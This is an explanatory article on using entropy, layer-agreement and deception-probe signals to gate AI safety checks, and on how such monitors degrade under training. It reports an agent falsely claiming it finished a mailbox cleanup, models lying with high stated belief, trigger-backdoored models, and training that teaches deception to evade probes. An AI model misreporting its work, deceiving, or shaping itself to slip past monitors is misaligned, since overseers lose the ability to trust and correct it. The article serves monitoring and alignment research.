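# Internal uncertainty signals as triggers for AI safety checks, and how they hold up under training

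## What internal signals measure and how a gate uses them

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes numbers through a stack of layers, then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most safety checks examine the model's input or output text. An internal signal is a number that a developer computes from the output probabilities, or from the numbers inside the layers, while the model runs. A gate is a rule that starts a safety check or an intervention only when an internal signal crosses a threshold.

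Cost is the main reason to build gates. A monitor can be a second language model that reads everything the first one handles, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. Most internal signals add almost no cost, because the model computes the underlying numbers anyway. Interrupting a model may also make it fail a task that it would otherwise have finished, so developers want to know when to intervene. Internal signals seem to indicate this. It is harder to know whether a signal will stay reliable once training has changed the model or rewarded it for a good reading, and that depends on what the signal measured originally.

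### Signals from the output probabilities

Each layer of the network computes one vector, typically thousands of numbers long, for each token of the text. These vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, called the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

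Token entropy is how spread out those probabilities are. With p(v) for the probability of token v, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

Suppose only four tokens are in play. If one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If all four have 0.25, it is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. To score a whole response, someone has to combine the values for its tokens, and Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, take the average, since a sum would grow with length whatever the content. (Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a score that merely tracks length can look more informative than it is.)

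One defect of token entropy is that uncertainty about phrasing raises it just as uncertainty about the facts does. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which a naive measure treats as three different answers. If each came up a third of the time, the entropy over the strings would be 1.58 bits, although all three give the same answer.

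Semantic entropy removes this defect by working on meanings. One samples several answers to the same question, groups together those that entail each other, and adds up the probabilities within each group. The formula in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) is then the ordinary entropy over the groups c:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

The three Paris answers form a single group, so their semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with a question about the target of the drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answered with the right protein variant and sometimes with a wrong one. If the samples were split evenly between the two, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit. They tested the method on 30 combinations of task and model, using models that are now old, and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Semantic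 entropy averaged 0.790 and the naive version 0.691. The method needed ten generations per question, which is a lot for a signal meant to save money. To get around this, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes small classifiers that predict semantic entropy directly from the activations.

Another approach is to have the model evaluate its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer it has proposed is correct. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, meaning that the probabilities they gave matched how often they were right. A related score, the probability that the model can answer a question, was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

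### Signals from the activations

The output matrix normally sees only the last layer. Nothing stops a researcher from applying it earlier, though, and reading off what the model would predict if the computation ended at, say, layer 20 of 32. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Layer agreement is how closely the predictions decoded from middle layers match the final one. A common yardstick is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

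JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(v) log₂ [P(v)/M(v)].

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap. If a middle layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the final layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.15 bits.

*SAKED* (2026) studies models that describe images. It compares each layer with the next one instead of the final one, and associates stable transitions between layers with more faithful descriptions. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) computes an uncertainty score at every layer, and finds that the scores for right and wrong answers start to separate several layers before the end. The relation between these layer-by-layer patterns and correctness is probably weak. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on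 Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), 97% of the correlations linked wrong answers to later commitment to a prediction, but 80% of those correlations were below 0.3.

The logit lens also assumes that middle layers already represent information in the format that the output matrix decodes, and often they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in two model families, the top decoded token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. Disagreement between layers may therefore come from the decoding rather than from a change in the model's prediction. The tuned lens reduces this problem by training a small correction for each layer. Even with a good decoder, a prediction read from a layer is correlational evidence and does not show that the layer caused the final output, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points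 out about the logit lens.

A probe reads the same vectors for another purpose. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations from labelled examples, for instance honest and deceptive answers. In the linear case, with x for the activation vector,

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. For example, if x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·x + b = 1.5, and the sigmoid function σ turns this into a score of 0.82. For text with many tokens, the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues averages w·x over all the tokens before applying the sigmoid.

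A probe learns whatever separates its training labels, which may be narrower than the label's name suggests. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a deception probe of this kind on several sorts of lie. At the earlier of two depths, its AUROC was 0.76 when a model had to convince a user of something false about itself, and 0.14 when a model denied hazardous knowledge that it had. The second result is much worse than guessing, because the probe scored most of those lies as less deceptive than the honest answers. A fresh probe, trained on that dataset and reading the activations at a follow-up question, reached 0.94, so there was a usable signal that the original probe did not pick up.

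### Three meanings of uncertainty

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that all eligible threads were gone. We might want to know how much the model wavered over that report, whether its activations contained a sign that the report was deceptive, or how confident a detector could be that it had found such a sign. People call all three "uncertainty", but they can vary independently.

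Token entropy, semantic entropy and P(True) are meant to estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. Braun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of this uncertainty, one that shows in the output probabilities and one that the model can put into words. They cite evidence that each independently predicts when a model will decline to answer.

A deception probe estimates how closely the current activations resemble those from examples labelled deceptive. Labelling these examples is hard because a false statement may be an honest mistake. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses exam questions to distinguish deception from error. The researchers keep a question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten in a neutral setting, then add a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches, they count the new answer as deceptive. The transcript may show no sign of the switch, so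 a monitor that reads only text cannot be used to detect it.

Another kind of uncertainty is the detector's uncertainty about its own verdict. Deceit scores of 0.98 and 0.02 are both confident verdicts, while a score of 0.5 is uncertain. This kind of uncertainty is useful for deciding which cases need more analysis. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers help unprompted and runs a slow second analysis only when its quick estimate falls close to the threshold. A cascade works on the same principle, with a detector that uses little compute passing only unclear cases to one that uses more.

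### Why confident misbehaviour can leave entropy low

Entropy is high when several continuations compete, so an entropy gate will not necessarily fire when a model is misbehaving. If training or a prompt has set the model firmly on a false answer, there may be no competing continuation, and entropy will be low for the same reason it is low for a plain fact.

Even ordinary errors can escape a gate that triggers on uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both document models giving wrong answers with high certainty even though they had the right answer available. Farquhar and colleagues limit semantic entropy to arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong or "lies" in pursuit of a reward. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to say "I don't know" says it with low entropy,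 so the gate can't distinguish honest refusals from confident correct answers.

To study deception, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models rate how likely each answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). When a prompt told the open model Qwen3-32B to answer falsely in a set of ethical scenarios, its reported belief fell by 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its commitment fell less. So a model can stand behind an answer more firmly than it rates that answer as true. The researchers also tried using a low average token probability in a response as a warning sign, but only as an exploratory one, because it does not directly measure truthfulness.

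A model's reported belief is its own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. Low reported belief worked well as a warning of deception, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt requested the deception and up to 0.89 when it did not. One of the answer-doubt signals can therefore detect deception. But training also shapes what a model reports about its answer, and Asad and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared in the prompt reported high belief in their false answers.

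### From a score to an action

The simplest gate compares a score s with a threshold τ and acts when s ≥ τ (or when s ≤ τ, for a signal like P(True), where a lower score is worse). *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares four actions that each insert a message into an AI agent's context: a prompt to reflect on the goal, feedback from a critic, a next action written by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. A gate can also block the output, send it to a more expensive monitor or call a person.

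Or it can steer the activations themselves. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write this as

h′ = h + m·α·v,

where h is the activation vector at one token, v a direction associated with some behaviour, α the strength of the push, and m the gate, which is 1 or 0. Setting m to 1 everywhere is the usual practice. It also pushes tokens that needed no correction, and fluency suffers as the strength goes up. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore fix a budget, the share of tokens that a gate may steer, and set the threshold to meet it.

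The same raw entropy value can mean different things in different models and tasks, so *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) rescales entropy between the 10th and 90th percentiles of some calibration data. It uses the previous token's entropy so that the value is ready before the next token appears. A common method tries to make the gate easier to trigger at high entropy by shrinking the threshold by a percentage. The paper warns that if the threshold is negative, shrinking it moves it up towards zero and makes the gate harder to trigger when the model is unsure.

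A gate can also use a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. *ExpSeek* (2026), which studies web-browsing agents, uses data to estimate a range that probably contains the right entropy threshold. The agent gets no help below this range and always gets help above it. Within the range, the chance of help rises linearly from 0 to 1.

### When intervening is worth it

Where should the threshold sit? Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, L the cost of the harm if it happens, and C the cost of intervening. Letting the output through costs p·L on average. Intervening costs C regardless, assuming for now that it always prevents the harm. So the rule is to intervene when

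p·L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

If a human review costs $5 and a harmful output costs $500, any output with more than a 1% chance of being harmful is worth reviewing.

Some interventions have a cost only when they are unnecessary. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) consider a model that reviews code changes, where rejecting a good change costs C_FR and accepting a bad one costs C_FA. If p is the probability that a change is bad, the expected cost is (1 − p)·C_FR for rejecting it and p·C_FA for accepting it, so the reviewer should reject when p ≥ C_FR/(C_FA + C_FR). If a bad acceptance is ten times as costly as a needless rejection, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. The first rule gives 0.1, so the choice between the rules matters little when the harm is large relative to the cost of a needless rejection.

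The assumption that intervening always works matters far more. If an intervention averts only a share e of the harm, the condition becomes p·e·L > C, and when e is near zero even a perfect detector is useless. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robot-control models. In the two main conditions with strong models, no real monitor had demonstrably lower cost than never intervening. Changing the intervention triggered by the same alarm could also change how good the outcome was. Intervening may even make things worse, which makes e negative. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, if a run was already going to get a full score, steering it could only lower that score.

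The rule also requires p to be a real probability, so the score must be calibrated. In a calibrated score, for example, one in five of the outputs that receive 0.2 turns out bad. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that a calibrated score lets a user apply the costs afterwards instead of building them into training. A probe's sigmoid produces numbers between 0 and 1, but that alone does not calibrate them. Calibration also depends on how common bad outputs are. If a probe is calibrated on a dataset where half the examples are bad, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an example is bad. If only 1% of real outputs are bad, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

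A threshold computed from costs can do worse than an arbitrary one if the probability estimate is poorly calibrated. When Fu and colleagues used thresholds without the rest of their system, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 scored 80.7% on F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), while a threshold computed from the costs scored 46.8%. They attribute this result to a poorly calibrated estimate of whether the user needed help.

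Costs should affect the threshold but not p. When a language model can see the costs, however, they can also change the probability it reports. Kudum and colleagues gave four deployed models the same code changes with the same evidence, and varied only the stated costs and the threshold that follows from them. Moving from equal costs to 10:1 shifted the reported probabilities by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. In one setting, a Mistral model returned the printed threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases. For all four models, taking the probability from the equal-cost prompt and applying the 10:1 threshold in code gave lower losses.

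### Counting hits and false alarms

At a given threshold, a detector has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad cases it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them bad, and a gate has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
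| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The gate catches 90 bad outputs, misses 10 and raises 99 false alarms. More than half of its alarms are false, despite the detector's respectable error rates, because harmless outputs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

Whether this is good enough depends on how bad the harm is compared with an intervention. A flagged output has a 48% chance (90/189) of being bad, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 0.1%. By the rule above, intervening only on flagged outputs makes sense as long as the harm is between roughly 2 and 980 times as bad as an intervention. Below that range it is better never to intervene, and above it to check everything. If the harm is 100 times as bad, the total loss with the gate is 189 interventions plus 10 harms, equivalent to 1,189 interventions. Doing nothing and checking everything would each be equivalent to 10,000.

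AUROC cannot replace this arithmetic. It summarises how well a detector ranks cases across all thresholds, including many that are impractical. It also ignores calibration, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through a separate open model, trained a probe for false claims on that model's activations, and obtained an AUROC of 0.979. At an FPR of 1%, the probe caught only 18.9% of the bad runs (7 out of 37). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. With a TPR of 18.9% at a 1% FPR, the gate in the table would catch 19 bad outputs instead of 90, with the same 99 false alarms.

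In that experiment, the TPR is measured per run but the FPR is measured per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, which is surely not quite true, an FPR of 1% per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs of that length.

Rates measured on one mix of outputs are also misleading for a different mix. If only 0.1% of the 10,000 outputs were bad, the same gate would catch 9 of the 10 and still raise about 100 false alarms, so about 8% of alarms would be correct instead of 48%. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* takes its thresholds from 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and it tells practitioners to recalibrate them on held-out data from their own domain.

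## Theory: why a signal can fail once it is optimised

Recalibrating a threshold is enough if the mix of outputs has changed but the signal still tracks what it did before. It doesn't help if training has broken the link between the signal and what it tracked. Optimisation pressure, which is any training or selection that rewards a model for a better reading on a signal, can break that link. For example, researchers trust a deception probe because high scores went with deceptive answers in the examples they tested. If a developer then rewards the model for low scores, it may become more honest, or the result may be evasion, in which the unwanted behaviour (here, deception) continues while the score stays below the threshold.

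### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart said of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

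That sentence covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them, using G for the goal and M for the measure. For a deception probe, G would be how honest an answer is, and M would be the probe's honesty score. For an entropy gate, G would be whether the answer is right, and M would be how low the entropy is.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. Suppose true honesty and the probe's error are independent and both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. An answer that the probe rates at 3 then has an expected honesty of only 1.5. Choosing by the score still helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes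 it as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Entropy has the same weakness. Someone who samples twenty answers and keeps the one with the lowest entropy selects partly for correct answers and partly for stock phrasing.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Selection pushes outputs into a region where nobody has observed the relationship between the signal and its target, and where that relationship may not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Similarly, training hard against a probe can produce activations unlike the ordinary ones researchers fitted it to. An entropy threshold can have the same problem if developers set it on a model whose wrong answers mostly had entropies above 1 bit. If later training pushes nearly every answer below 0.2 bits, the old data provide almost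 no evidence about which answers in that range are wrong.

Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention changes the measure by a path that bypasses the goal. For example, developers can lower token entropy by turning down the temperature, a setting that controls how concentrated the token probabilities are. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01, and the entropy falls from 0.47 bits to 0.10, although the model has gained no information. A hidden common cause can have a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model (a network that scores answers during training) may then learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores yields longer ones that are no better. Similarly, if the deceptive examples used to build a probe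 happened to be wordy, training the model to write concisely would lower the probe's score on both lies and truthful answers.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect here, named after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. They write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's measure. A training reward that adds a bonus for a low probe score has this form. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects aside because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate the measure, and it advised caution about extrapolating to stronger ones. A model could deliberately manipulate an internal signal only if it had some control over its own activations or probabilities, and theory can't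 settle whether it does.

The damage also depends on how often the measure's errors are very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Long tails, in which very large errors are more common, favour the strong form.

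Suppose a probe fails completely on one answer in 1,000, giving a flagrant lie the best possible score. If a developer samples 10 answers and keeps the best-scoring one, it will be one of these lies about 1% of the time. With 1,000 samples the chance is about 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. So with the same probe, light selection makes the answers more honest but heavy selection makes them less honest. Large errors are probably realistic, given how badly the deception probe of Moustafa and colleagues did on one kind of lie.

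### How pressure reaches a signal

Developers can put a signal under optimisation pressure in several ways, which differ in what the model can change to get a better reading. The table lists them from most to least direct.

| How the reading enters development | What can change to improve it |
|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the probe | The activations directly, and the text |
| Reward from the trained model's own activations | The text, and the activations as a side effect |
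| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | The text only |
| The detector labels training data | Whatever separates the labelled examples, including the detector's mistakes |
| Developers choose between finished models | Nothing inside a model, only which one they use |

Most training uses gradient descent. It computes how a small change in each of the model's weights θ would alter a loss (a number that measures error), then moves every weight slightly to lower the loss. A developer can add λ·s to the loss, where s is the probe's score and λ sets how much it counts. By the chain rule, the update then contains

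λ · (∂s/∂x) · (∂x/∂θ),

where x is the activation vector. The factor ∂s/∂x gives the direction in which the activations have to move for the score to change fastest. For a linear probe this is simply the direction of the probe's own weights. A vector thousands of numbers long can shift along one direction while the rest of the computation, including whatever produces a deceptive answer, stays much as it was. The result is obfuscated activations, which a detector reads as harmless although the behaviour remains. Models have defeated detectors on their activations when training optimised directly against those detectors, as Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire acknowledges in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026).

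Reinforcement learning uses the score differently. The model writes responses, each response earns a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. With π(y) for the probability that the model gives to response y and R(y) for its reward, the usual update follows the average of

R(y) · ∇ log π(y).

The developer can subtract the probe's score from R(y). The score then only scales the update, which is calculated from the gradients of the token probabilities, so no term in the update directly pushes the activations towards a lower score. Within any one version of the model, the same text gives the same activations, so responses to one prompt can have different scores only if their text differs.

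The activations can still drift, because every update changes the weights. If the drift makes the probe miss some deceptive responses, those responses get more reward, and training reinforces them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, describes how the reward can favour evasion that first arises by chance. Once the system produces a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the alarm, it will repeat that plan more often. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm may also get some reward, and further training can make the evasion more complete.

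Suppose a model is dishonest in 500 of 1,000 responses, and a probe with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks each one. An honest response earns 0.5 for the task, a dishonest one earns 1, and a flag subtracts 1. The probe flags 450 of the dishonest responses, so dishonesty earns 0.1 on average while honesty earns 0.49. Training will push towards honesty as long as it can't separate the 50 missed responses from the other 450. If the missed responses share a textual feature that training can reinforce, producing more like them is the best strategy available, because each earns 1. Raising the task reward for honest responses to 1 removes nearly all of that advantage. The outcome therefore depends on how easily the model can find an honest way to do well, as well as on the probe's accuracy.

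Neel Nanda makes a similar argument about training in general in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). If a model can do well at a task only by breaking the safeguard, the safeguard has to be very robust. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, the safeguard only has to be harder to break than the acceptable way is to learn.

A commenter on Nanda's post disagreed that gradients are the worse threat. The commenter expected that training with gradients through one probe would disable only that probe, while reinforcement learning would teach the model to think in a way that evades many probes at once. Nanda replied that only experiments could settle the question. Another point in the discussion was that a reward model with a linear final layer is more or less a probe on a network's last activations, and developers have trained against such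 reward models for years without an obvious disaster for interpretability.

Nanda worries more about retraining the probe during training, say every 100 steps, than about keeping it fixed. Retraining makes the method more effective in the short run, because a new probe can recover the signal if the activations have only shifted. But repeated retraining also pushes the model towards activations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, Nanda expects that developers can probably train another one afterwards. A commenter objected that if a new linear probe has been able to follow the shifts so far, this may well continue, and that Nanda had not shown otherwise. The objection is fair, but losing the ability to train new probes would be much worse than losing one probe.

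To remove drift from the calculation, the developer can run the trained model's text through a frozen copy, an unchanged earlier version of the model, and apply the probe to the copy's activations. The resulting score, s₀, depends on the response y and the copy's fixed weights. Since θ affects s₀ only through the choice of y, training can lower the score only by changing the text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used this arrangement against hallucinations, and their probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model afterwards.

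Even if the trained model can influence the frozen copy only through its text, it can learn to evade detection by writing false statements that the copy misreads as true. If the trained model learns a fact during training and then lies about it, the copy may also have no internal sign that the statement is false. A partial safeguard is a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model. It discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model, and text that fools a probe may often be of this kind. But the penalty also limits useful changes, and it gives no protection if the evasive text is ordinary.

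A developer can also keep the detector out of the training loop and use it only to label data. The model then gets no scores for new responses, so it cannot experiment until it finds one that escapes detection. It learns only from the labels, including any mistakes in them. Suppose a developer takes the 10,000 outputs from the earlier example, discards the 189 that the gate flagged, and trains the next model on the rest. The share of bad outputs falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But the gate missed all 10 of the bad outputs that remain, so any bad behaviour the next model learns from them will tend to be the kind the gate doesn't catch.

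Labelling can do more harm if reviewers prefer a successful lie to the truth, because the lies the detector misses then become examples to imitate. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which lie-detector labels led to honesty under some conditions and evasion under others. The outcome depends heavily on how many bad examples the detector misses. It also depends heavily on the training method, because a method that keeps generating new responses and scoring them with a model of the labels is close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

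The least direct pressure comes from developers who look at readings only to decide which finished model to use. Matt MacDermott works through a case in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). Each idea for training a model has a 10% chance of producing an aligned one, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. A developer who trains models from random ideas until one passes gets an aligned model with probability

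(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

This takes between five and six models on average, because only 18% of them pass.

Now suppose the developer trains against the test instead, and that a tiny change of weights would turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. The penalty will probably produce that change. Passing then carries no information, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. The 50% figure follows from the set-up, but MacDermott admits that the argument about training against the test is intuition, since nobody can be sure which path gradient descent will take.

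That set-up is generous. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models were aligned, and they were only twice as likely to pass, a pass would raise the chance of alignment to just 2%. A commenter pointed out that training ideas are not independent draws, because many of them will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. Developers also keep and vary the recipes that scored well instead of drawing at random, and after enough rounds this becomes a slow kind of training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* similarly argues from natural selection that if capability training continues after training on interpretability tools, a model will relearn bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. Checking a detector once before release puts little pressure on it, but adjusting the recipe for fifty rounds until the alarms stop could put a lot on it.

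### Silent failure

A gate usually raises fewer alarms both when it loses accuracy and when the model it monitors improves. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad and the gate's FPR is 1%. Suppose training lowers its TPR from 90% to 30% and changes nothing else.

| | TPR 90% | TPR 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 90 | 30 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Total alarms | 189 | 129 |
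| Bad outputs missed | 10 | 70 |

Alarms fall by about a third, and misses rise sevenfold. If a harmful output is 100 times as bad as an intervention, the total loss rises from the equivalent of 1,189 interventions to 7,129.

A team that reviews every alarm will see that 23% of them are now correct instead of 48%, but it cannot tell from the alarms alone whether the gate has failed or training has worked. If training had cut the bad outputs from 100 to 33 while the TPR stayed at 90%, the gate would have flagged about 30 bad outputs and raised about 100 false alarms, the same as in the case of failure. It would have missed 3 bad outputs instead of 70, but the team would not see this difference by reviewing alarms.

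With an entropy gate, false alarms may fall too, because training that makes a model more confident about everything lowers the entropy of both right and wrong answers. If the FPR dropped to 0.3% and the TPR to 30%, there would be about 60 alarms instead of 189, and the team might wrongly conclude that the gate had improved.

The missing information is in the unflagged outputs, so somebody has to read some of them. After the fall in TPR, 70 of the 9,871 unflagged outputs are bad, or 0.71%. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

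1 − (1 − 0.0071)ⁿ,

and it reaches 95% at n = 421. At $5 a review, as in the earlier cost example, this is about $2,100. A sample of that size with no misses in it is good evidence that the TPR hasn't fallen so far.

Finding a miss is much weaker evidence. Before the fall, 10 of 9,811 unflagged outputs were bad, and the same audit would have found at least one of them 35% of the time. Finding at least one miss is therefore only 2.7 times as likely with the broken gate as with the working one. If a team initially puts the chance that its gate has broken at 10%, finding one or more misses should raise that to about 23%, which hardly justifies stopping a deployment.

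The number of misses found is more useful than whether any were found. In a sample of 421 unflagged outputs, the chance of finding three or more misses is 57% if the gate has failed and about 1% if it hasn't. A larger sample distinguishes the two cases more reliably. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 2 misses if the gate works and 14 if it has failed. Raising the alarm at seven or more misses would catch the failure about 99% of the time and give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Reviewing those 2,000 outputs would cost $10,000, compared with $945 for all 189 of the original alarms.

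Audits need a much larger sample when the bad behaviour is rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were bad, reviewers would have to check about 4,200 unflagged outputs for a 95% chance of finding a miss after the same fall in TPR. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only half, the original audit needs about 840 outputs instead of 421. Reviewers who have only the transcript may be unable to judge some cases, because a wrong answer can be deception or just a mistake, as *Misalignment classifiers* points out. Audits therefore work best for behaviour that leaves evidence, such as tampering with a scoring script. They work worst for deception that leaves little evidence, which is what people most want probes to detect.

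### The dispute over training on internals

If a safety signal can fail without anyone noticing and audits are expensive, training on it at all seems reckless. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes the thoughts more aligned and partly makes them harder to detect. He wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique". Byrnes quotes the passage and endorses it for straightforward training of language models. Mowshowitz's rule is that developers should train only on the final output, and never on the method by which the model reached it or on the tool that inspects the method, because they need that tool to find out when something is wrong.

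In early 2026, Goodfire proposed using interpretability tools to shape what models learn. Satya Benson argued in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) that this was an instance of the forbidden technique, because pressure on any interpretability tool eventually degrades it. McGrath replied that the worry is reasonable for naive methods, but that fairly simple changes, such as using a frozen copy, have held up under substantial training in Goodfire's experiments.

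Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects to the rule itself. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, such as a judge's rating of the final text, and a model can learn to please the judge without behaving well. Some goals may be much easier to specify through internals, such as having the model do the right thing for the right reason rather than because it knows someone is watching. Nanda considers it an open empirical question whether internals are worse to train on than behaviour.

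Bronson Schoen replied in the comments that training on internals differs from training on behaviour because it leaves the developer nothing further to check. A developer who trains on outputs can still read the model's written reasoning, and one who suspects the reasoning can still examine the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears from view, an obvious possibility is that the activations are now obfuscated. Schoen also expects companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it causes concealment, and argues that they should first show that it doesn't.

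This seems to me the critics' strongest point, and it is narrower than the slogan because it requires only that an independent check survive training, not that every internal signal be left out of training. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, which need not all fail together. A non-linear probe may work where a linear one has failed, or a probe for one concept may still work after a probe for another has failed. Nanda also doubts that the check is worth much yet, and does not trust any existing lie detector. But a weak check can still show that something has changed, and it would be a pity to lose it through training before anyone has learned how good it could become.

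Byrnes considers whether a different design of learning system could avoid this problem. In Byrnes's view, the human brain keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts that learn in different ways. A reward can depend on a belief, such as that a friend is suffering, without directly changing that belief. If a machine had the same separation, developers could read its beliefs with an interpretability tool and use the result to train only its desires, so the training would not directly undermine the tool. Language models lack this separation, and Byrnes thinks that even a system with it could still learn to evade the tool indirectly.

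The more immediate proposal is to use some tools in training and hold others out. A held-out monitor is a detector that developers never train against, so that they can use it to check whether the trained-on one still works. McGrath suggests using tools that need little compute for training, where they have to run constantly, and slow, thorough ones for testing, where they run once before release. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* likewise makes this choice tool by tool, with some better used in training and others better kept in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the main difficulty is that being held out is a matter of degree. Two monitors may share blind spots, or training against one may damage the other. McGrath concedes a version of this, since many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information.

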